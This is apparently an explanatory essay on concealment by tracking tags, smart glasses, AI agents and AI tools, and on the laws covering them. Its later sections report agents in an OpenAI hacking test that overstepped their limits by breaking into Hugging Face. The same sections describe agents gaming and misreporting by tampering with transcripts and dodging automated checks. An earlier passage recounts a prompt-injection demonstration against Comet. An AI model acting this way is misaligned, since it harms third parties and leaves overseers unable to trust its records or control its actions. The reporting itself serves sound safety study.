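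### Silenced tags and the law on tracking

By early 2022, resellers were offering AirTags that no longer made a sound. Tom's Guide's *You can now buy 'silent' AirTags that won't beep* describes listings on Etsy and eBay at $75 and $82, compared with Apple's price of $29. The Etsy seller said buyers had wanted them for bikes, pets and power tools. The eBay seller promised that a thief would be less likely to discover the tag.

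A silenced tag still broadcasts, so a phone can still warn about it. But the tag no longer makes the sound that helps a victim find it and warns people whose phones give no alert. Delano and colleagues rate the impact of physical alterations as high but the overall risk as medium, partly because the alterations take some skill. They rate covertly placed GPS trackers as high risk. These trackers often rely on mobile or satellite links and may never have supported the alerts, so a stalker who wants to avoid alerts may not need to alter anything. In Malwarebytes' *A worrying Etsy listing reveals the stalking potential of Apple's AirTags*, Eva Galperin similarly observed that nobody had bothered to silence Tiles because they don't beep the way AirTags do.

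As with the descramblers in *Herring*, the price premium shows that buyers wanted the alteration, but not why. Fear of theft is a plausible honest reason to want a silent tag. Suppose, using invented figures, that one tag buyer in 1,000 intends to stalk someone and that stalkers are 20 times as likely as other buyers to choose a silenced tag. Only about 2% of silenced tags would then go to stalkers.

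The Etsy seller eventually took the listing down. In a statement printed by The Next Web (2022), the seller said they had not previously considered the harmful uses and accepted that these outweighed the good ones. Other sellers carried on, and MacRumors found silent AirTags for sale on sites like eBay in 2026.

Prosecutors would struggle to use the federal stalkerware statute against sellers of trackers that evade anti-stalking alerts, because it covers devices for intercepting communications, and the definition of an electronic communication excludes signals from a tracking device. State laws on covert tracking mostly concern the person who uses the tag. California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to use an electronic tracking device to determine a person's location or movements, and Texas prohibits installing a tracker on a vehicle that someone else owns or leases. Neither offence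 requires the tag to be hidden or silent, so an AirTag that beeps in a former partner's car is just as illegal as a silent one. California's law also exempts tracking a vehicle with the registered owner's consent, and that owner may be the abuser.

### Recording lights on smart glasses

Smart glasses with AI assistants raise the same problem with cameras. Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video. According to Meta (2026), the light has no off switch, and from the second generation on, the camera stops working if the glasses detect that the light is blocked. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's eyewear partner sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, so many bystanders depend on this light.

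The recording light on Meta's AI glasses is a modest safeguard even when it works. Critics say that some people don't know what the blinking means or can't see it well in daylight (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* describes a hobbyist who disables the light for a growing list of customers around the United States.

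Meta's terms of service already prohibited tampering. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* reports that in July 2026 Meta began rolling out a mandatory update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the recording light. Meta says it also removes ads for tampering services, bans accounts and takes legal action against sellers, including those outside its platforms. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) describes another gap in the safeguard, which Meta was fixing by late August. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has called the misuse of cameras "a cat and mouse game", according to Quartz (2026).

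State legislators have proposed putting the light into law.

| State | Status | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1130 | Vetoed in September 2026 | A prominent recording indicator on wearable devices sold from 2028; a ban on disabling it; a ban on some recording without consent in places of business |
| Louisiana | Enacted in 2026 | Wearers must tell people in direct conversation with them that they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions |
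| Pennsylvania, House Bill 2603 | Advanced by a House committee in October 2026 | A visible recording indicator; a ban on disabling it; no identifying of non-users by their biometric data |

California's bill would have made disabling the light punishable by up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,500, or both. An earlier draft would have made concealment an offence in itself. According to PPC Land, it applied even if the wearer never recorded anything, and it covered acquiring the technology to disable the light.

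Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that invasive uses of the glasses called for legislation. He vetoed the bill because it could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and because it duplicated existing privacy law, Sataua reports. The worry about smartwatches is reasonable, though legislators could address it with a narrower definition. The duplication argument is weaker because the laws he cited punish secret recording in private places and of confidential conversations, and a victim has to discover the recording before anyone can enforce them. A ban on disabling the light would let the police act earlier.

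### The maker, the modifier or the user

Apple built the alerts and the sound, so concealment isn't evidence of its intent, and claims against it have to rest on carelessness. Life360 is a harder case because it designed the concealment itself, and it can't claim ignorance because it discussed stalkers in its own announcement. But a company that wanted stalkers as customers would be unlikely to require their passports. Anti-Theft Mode is therefore poor evidence of a harmful purpose, but fairly good evidence that Life360 knew of a risk and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. A court could decide whether that decision was reasonable if a negligence case ever gets past arbitration.

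Whether altering a product suggests malicious intent depends largely on whether honest customers could want the alteration. A seller of silenced tags can say they help owners track stolen property without alerting the thief, at least until buyers or the press reveal that the tags are also used for stalking. A seller who carries on after that without asking questions looks more like a wilfully blind vendor. Someone who disables recording lights has no similar defence, because the service is worth $60 mainly to someone who wants to film people without their noticing.

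Even so, people who want to film unnoticed don't always mean harm. A wearer might be gathering evidence of abuse, as users of Bright Sky's journal do. Meta also points out that phones and action cameras have never had such a light, although people can usually see when someone is pointing a phone at them. A disabled light therefore suggests that the user meant to record covertly, but investigators need to see the footage or know where the user filmed it to judge whether the user meant harm.

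Where someone puts a tracking tag is better evidence of their intent than whether it evades alerts. An AirTag sewn into a former girlfriend's coat is strong evidence of stalking even if it is unaltered, whereas it is normal for an owner to keep a silenced one on their own bicycle. Turning on Tile's Anti-Theft Mode may count slightly in an owner's favour, because it requires ID, which stalkers have more reason than other people to avoid handing over.

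With smart glasses, the inference of malicious intent could shift from a wearer who disables the recording light to the maker. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, and that executives had discussed leaving the light off while they did so. The plans could change, and neither Meta nor the wearer would keep or have access to the raw footage. Meta's published promise is that the light blinks when the glasses capture content "for your gallery", so glasses like these might technically comply with it. The people in front of them would still have no warning, even though nobody had tampered with the glasses.

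## What does it show when AI software passes as a person or hides from checks?

Some web browsers now include an AI agent that can shop, book travel and fill in forms through its user's own accounts. The website may have no way to tell the agent's clicks from the user's. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over its browser, Comet, whose agent was shopping in Amazon's store. Comet's users know about the agent because they instruct it, so if it is disguised, only Amazon is being deceived.

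### How software names itself to a website

When a browser requests a page, it sends the site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and the operating system. The browser can put anything in this line. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome. In its complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon said the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

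Sending another browser's user-agent string is weak evidence of bad intent, because harmless browsers do it too. Many sites turn features off for browsers they don't recognise, so a new browser that identifies itself accurately may not work properly. As Educated Guesswork points out, the Vivaldi browser mostly sends Chrome's string and Brave often does something similar. Even Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari, for the same historical reason.

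Amazon had a better argument about Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon said the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping and that Perplexity later resumed it in disguise (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon also alleged that within a day of its putting up a technical block, Perplexity released an update that got around it.

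If the last allegation is true, the timing is good evidence that Perplexity meant to defeat Amazon's block. But the update is much weaker evidence that Perplexity meant any harm. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site. An agent that identified itself therefore could not have used a customer's account to buy anything, so Perplexity had about as much reason to hide an agent that served customers faithfully as one that cheated them.

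### What the courts decided

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's accounts while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered those accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of *Power Ventures*, an earlier case about Facebook, in which a site could revoke an outside company's access even if users had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

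On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges doubted that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that they first found that Perplexity's computers did not communicate with Amazon's. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.

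The judges concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. They also ruled out the Assistant as the one gaining access, because "whoever" in the statute means a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool", they wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They added that any ambiguity in a criminal statute should count against liability, and that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

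The ruling turned on who had accessed the site. The disguise was part of the background, although SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) places the missing user-agent string "at the core of the dispute". The refusal to use a string would have mattered more to whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, but ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges did not reach that question.

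Amazon's complaint also included a claim under a separate part of the CFAA, which covers access "with intent to defraud". Amazon alleged that Perplexity showed this intent partly by concealing the agent's activity. Amazon did not base its injunction request on that part, so the appeals court did not need to consider whether the concealment suggested fraud. The claim may not succeed, because it also requires access.

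The judges' account of who accesses the site is open to serious objections. In its request for a rehearing before 11 judges, Amazon argued that a user may simply say "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through to the purchase (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The user in that example never chose to visit Amazon. A software industry group supported the request, saying the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

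At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer also pointed out that the agent stops working if someone cuts its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork calls this an accident of engineering, because Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer and Amazon would presumably be just as unhappy. But if the model's location doesn't settle who is responsible, neither does the fact that the traffic comes from the user's computer, since Perplexity can change the browser's behaviour remotely.

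The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), and the case continues in the lower court. The August ruling is only a prediction about who will win under two statutes. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company might still count as accessing a website if it controls its agent more closely or if its servers contact the website directly. Tort and contract claims remain possible, and according to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

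Disguise may matter more in a contract claim. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping (collecting data automatically) and using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, according to Ropes & Gray. But the people who have agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers, and suing them would conflict with the aim of protecting them.

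### The case for automation without a label

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations in a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Perplexity. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) is mainly about limiting the CFAA to break-ins, but several of its examples also show why honest automated tools may need to run without identifying themselves.

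ProPublica's reporters used a program that simulated a shopper without a Prime membership to investigate how Amazon ranks products, and found that the ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers studying Airbnb used automated browsers to send hosts booking inquiries from invented guests. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than identical guests with distinctively white ones. A host who knew that an inquiry was part of a discrimination study would have had a strong reason to behave better. American law has long accepted this kind of deception offline, by testers who pose as tenants to find out whether a landlord discriminates.

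The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed its own brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed the August ruling for similar reasons. Its *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls the ruling a win for "user control" and for independent journalism and research.

These are good reasons to protect journalists and auditors, but they don't help Perplexity much, because Comet wasn't auditing anybody. The argument from competition fits Perplexity better. EFF describes how airlines and other companies have used the CFAA for decades against services that compare prices. An agent can ignore the sponsored products that Amazon places high in its search results, and Perplexity says Amazon's real worry is losing advertising (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Amazon disputes this. If Perplexity is right,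 a label would mostly help Amazon exclude a rival.

EFF also warns that a site with a veto over the software people use could ban password managers or screen readers. That is a fair worry about Amazon's legal theory, but a duty to label agents wouldn't have to give sites that veto.

### The case for identification

Amazon's main argument for labels is security. An agent can mistake text on a web page for instructions from its user, which attackers exploit through "prompt injection". In a demonstration by the browser company Brave, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail. A seller on Amazon could try to hide instructions in a product photo. If Amazon knew which sessions involved agents, it could ask the human to confirm unusual orders.

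Educated Guesswork doubts that security concerns explain Amazon's lawsuit, because ordinary browser bugs can do as much damage and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers for being slow to fix them. The Ninth Circuit judges also found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited. Even if Amazon exaggerated the danger, labelling agents would be useful, because a site can't design precautions for agents it doesn't recognise.

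Labels could also help to catch fraud if honest agents used them. In an invented example, 90% of fraudulent agents hide, and so do 80% of honest ones because sites block any agent that identifies itself. A fraudulent agent is then only about 1.1 times as likely to hide as an honest one, so hiding is almost no evidence of fraud. If sites let labelled agents in and only 5% of honest agents still hid, a fraudulent agent would be 18 times as likely to hide. Sites that block every labelled agent therefore make hiding weaker evidence of fraud.

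The last argument is that the site didn't consent. Amazon clearly didn't want these agents in its store, and Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks why the law shouldn't support that preference. He also expects site owners to claim more than they need whenever the law lets them enforce such preferences. A reasonable compromise, which neither the CFAA nor the August ruling provides, would require agents to identify themselves when using private accounts, limit a site's freedom to exclude them for commercial reasons, and exempt genuine audits.

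### Products sold on being undetectable

Comet's makers advertise it as a browser that does your errands, but some other AI products attract users mainly because they conceal something. A useful test for these products is to ask who would still want them without the concealment. The judges in *Herring* made a similar comparison between altered descramblers and ordinary ones.

Cluely, a start-up, launched in 2025 with the slogan "cheat on everything". Its program follows a video call and suggests answers in a window that other people on the call can't see when the user shares a screen. Columbia University had suspended one of Cluely's founders, Roy Lee, after he built an earlier tool for getting through coding interviews. The hidden window can be harmless. A salesperson may want prompts that the customer can't read, just as a lecturer keeps notes out of the audience's sight. But an interviewer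 or examiner is trying to find out what the candidate can do alone, so secret help defeats the purpose. A candidate who needs help because of a disability can ask the examiner to approve it and then use it openly.

If Cluely's hidden window became visible, a salesperson using it would look slightly less polished, but a candidate using it to cheat would be caught. The product's original slogan is better evidence of what its makers expected than the window is. Cluely later promoted the product more for sales calls and meeting notes, so its current marketing is weaker evidence, though the same window can still fool an examiner.

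Tools called "humanizers" rewrite AI-written text so that detection software will judge a person to have written it. They may also fool a teacher, an editor or a client. Apart from the disguise, they offer only paraphrasing, which customers can get elsewhere. This suggests malicious intent, but detectors also make mistakes that harm honest writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers.

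A student whose own writing keeps getting flagged as AI-generated has an honest reason to use a humanizer, like the software company whose harmless program keeps setting off virus scanners. A teacher who finds that a student used one should therefore ask for drafts or talk to the student before concluding that a machine wrote the essay. A seller who promises students that they can hand in machine-written essays without being caught does not have that reason.

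Crawlers are programs that fetch large numbers of web pages, for example to build a search index or to train AI models. Site owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a public file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of using crawlers that hid their identity. Cloudflare had set up new websites with robots.txt files that disallowed all crawlers, then asked Perplexity's service about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare also said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another one visited that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity responded that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling.

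Google and Reddit have separately sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraping services. The complaints, as Educated Guesswork quotes them, allege that SerpApi advised customers on making automated requests look like ordinary users' traffic. Such disguises deceive site owners. A crawler can use its real name and still build a search engine, as Google's does, so disguises are mostly useful for taking pages whose owners have refused access. Covert audits are the main honest exception, and they usually need far fewer pages than an AI company does.

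Comet's Assistant, a shopping agent, fetches the pages one customer wants, while a crawler may copy a whole site for its operator's benefit. Calling both "bots" hides this difference. The user's consent partly answers Amazon's objection to the Assistant, but it doesn't answer a site's objection to a crawler copying all its contents.

AI tools for scammers are the hardest to explain innocently. In 2023, sellers on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot that lacked the usual safeguards and could write convincing fraudulent emails. Others sell software that changes a caller's face or voice during a live conversation, so that the victim believes they are talking to a relative, a manager or a new lover.

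Tools that imitate voices and faces often have honest uses. Film-makers can change an actor's face and tell the audience, and people who have lost their voice can use a synthetic one without pretending to be somebody else. Only the scammer needs the other person to be mistaken about who is speaking, so the realism of a general voice or face tool is poor evidence of its maker's intent. Advertisements on criminal forums and advice on deceiving victims are much better evidence, as they are for sellers of malware concealment.

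| Product | Who is deceived | What survives without the hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent that looks like an ordinary browser | The shop | Nearly everything, if the shop admits labelled agents |
| Hidden help in interviews and exams | Interviewers and examiners, at other candidates' expense | Meeting notes, sales prompts and approved assistance |
| Humanizers | Teachers, editors and clients | Paraphrasing, but no protection from false accusations |
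| Undeclared crawlers | Site owners | Search and archives, but few covert audits |
| Face, voice and writing tools sold to scammers | Victims of fraud | Film, accessibility and ordinary writing help |

The test works well for scam tools and exam help. It is less reliable for humanizers and crawlers, because a few honest users need to avoid detection. Those users can usually explain themselves afterwards. For example, an auditor can publish the method, and a student can produce drafts. Refusing to explain even in confidence, once the need for secrecy has passed, is more suspicious than the original evasion.

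### Laws that require AI to disclose itself

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead a person online about its artificial identity, but only if the user is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. Someone who chats for months with a program posing as a human has no claim under this law if no one uses the program to sell anything or influence a vote.

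The law wouldn't cover Comet's disguise either. It defines a bot as an automated account where substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. The Assistant, however, uses a real customer's account at that customer's request. The law also protects people, but Comet allegedly misled a company's server.

A newer California law, SB 243, partly fills the gap for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, their operators have had to disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Nobody has to prove that the operator meant to deceive. Under Utah's 2024 law, a business that uses a chatbot in ordinary commerce has to disclose that it is an AI if the customer asks. Like Tile's Scan and Secure, this rule helps only people who already suspect something.

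Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader than any of these. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and, like the duty to notify in the stalkerware cases, doesn't depend on the company's intent. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

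The article also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a way machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to give providers of systems already on the market somewhat longer to comply with this requirement. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake generally has to disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

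A humanizer that substantially rewrites a passage with AI arguably generates text, so under Article 50 its provider would have to mark the result as artificial, even though customers pay for text that passes as human. The provider could argue that the tool only assists with standard editing, which the article exempts, but this would be hard to reconcile with advertising it as a way to beat detectors. A student who submits the text usually has no duty under Article 50, because an essay for a teacher isn't published to inform the public.

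Much of the other hiding also falls outside the article. A candidate using Cluely speaks to the interviewer in person, so the interviewer isn't interacting directly with an AI. A crawler or shopping agent deals mainly with servers, although an agent that chats with a human in customer service would be interacting directly with a person. Scammers will presumably ignore the article, as they already ignore fraud law. It will mainly affect companies that want to stay in business in Europe and might otherwise let customers believe that a chatbot is a person.

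## What have AI agents hidden in practice?

Perplexity chose the browser name that Comet sent to Amazon, but AI agents have also hidden things without being asked to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes many such cases in its public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue lists incidents in which an agent deliberately took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, and it had 44 by June 2026.

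METR scores each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. *Deception* is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples such as lying to the user, erasing evidence and choosing an approach because it was less likely to be detected. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task's bounds, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation.

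Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the catalogue can't include incidents that nobody caught. METR also found that agents were much weaker at stealth than at engineering, so they may have left their logs intact because they weren't able to alter them.

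The catalogue depends heavily on what companies disclose. METR took 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its new models), including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and only three from OpenAI. The difference probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave. Two more incidents came anonymously from companies. METR chose the other 18 from more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own tests, picking the most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the incidents more realistic. Oddly, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored each incident within its tier, even though seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card.

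These cases don't give a likelihood ratio, because the catalogue contains only misbehaviour and doesn't show how often agents conceal something while doing what their users want. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them or appear to have finished them. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

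### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents altered their own records during a test at OpenAI. The company was running two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

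OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board by 13 July, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought, the running notes that a model makes before it acts.

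On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. By the next day, agents were breaking into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

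The trouble had started two months earlier. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | A team saw some of this late in the month |
| 26 June – 4 July | Gained administrator access to the software store, then overloaded it | An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they let the test run on; they took the store offline on 5 July |
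| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know about the attack |
| 13–19 July | Broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July; OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

The agents' messages were not very well hidden. OpenAI's staff found the first message board in June, two weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp what it meant.

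### Why the agents altered their records

Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that agents can't break into 30–40% of the targets through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

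Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into its target. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents obtained them. But some had read ExploitGym's paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag through the intended flaw. They concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, and fail any agent that had taken the shortcut.

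This mistake explains most of the hiding. The agents wanted to make a flag look honestly won. Those whose transcripts already contained the shortcut flag called themselves "poisoned", and they also wanted to remove the evidence that they had seen it earlier. Wijk and colleagues believe that projects to fool the evaluation made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began.

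At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 succeeded to some degree, or roughly 7% of about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators found only alterations that were small, obvious tests, and no agent that had erased earlier evidence. They acknowledge that subtler alterations would have been harder to find.

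OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. The monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had fooled them. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, so they couldn't address the discrepancy.

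The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort to pass the test. In early coverage, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

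Their evidence includes an AI's classification of the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the attack's busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score, but the attack didn't improve their results.

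The goal of a passing score doesn't explain everything individual agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to give the others information. One hesitated to end its run early because it still had a very large budget, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. These agents were collecting access that might be useful later, which is more worrying than cheating on one task, although the access they sought still mostly served the group's effort to cheat.

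The AI agents began altering transcripts on 9 July to hide the shortcut to the flag, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. An investigator who treated the alterations as a cover-up of the attack would have been mistaken. Jerome Jackson's flight from drug agents in Chicago was open to the same kind of mistake, because nothing tied it to the crime charged.

OpenAI thinks training contributed to the agents' behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to copy the original and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also believes that agents learned to leave messages for one another partly because it had trained them to work in teams. These findings explain the cheating and the message board better than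 the tampering, but they fit the idea of learned concealment, because OpenAI rewarded results that agents sometimes produced by methods it would have forbidden.

### Who the agents were hiding from

The agents hid mostly from machines. In every case of tampering that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's written reasons were about tricking the automated scorer, never a person. The agents also didn't try to disguise their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could have read. One agent supposed its thoughts weren't "necessarily logged".

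Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. In the examples the investigators read, agents worked around a check because it blocked their next step, and didn't appear to have a longer-term plan to stay hidden.

The clearest attempts to fool people targeted Hugging Face. Agents gave malicious files and code changes bland, false descriptions, such as labeling one a routine test. Calling a monitoring app "WiFi Service" is the same trick. Such cases were rare in the transcripts, and OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

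Silence was far more common. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, and none that did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify, but didn't look for anyone else. Their silence is weaker evidence of an intention to hide than an employee's would be, because an agent in a sealed test may have had no obvious way to reach a person.

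### Agents that objected

Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood their attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds, and found that the agents often said so. The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

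More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. One agent in the investigators' sample refused altogether. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, described this as malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI also quotes agents that walked away, including one that described the break-in as "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." The investigators found no case in which an agent that refused told a human what the others were doing.

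Other agents were inconsistent about what they refused to do. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", in the investigators' paraphrase, but kept using stolen credentials. Another suggested to the board that they send a polite email asking the owner of a private dataset for access. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with everybody vetoed the idea, saying it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

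Agents that raised objections could also drop them easily. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent, which had no right to give permission, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

Some agents in the same test came across the same message board and declined, which makes it harder to excuse the other agents' behavior as the only possible response to an impossible task. But the test doesn't show how the models would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT.

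### The investigators and their terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, and the extra time changed the findings a great deal. After the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which by OpenAI's estimate covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They did not learn that agents had successfully altered transcripts until the third visit, when OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

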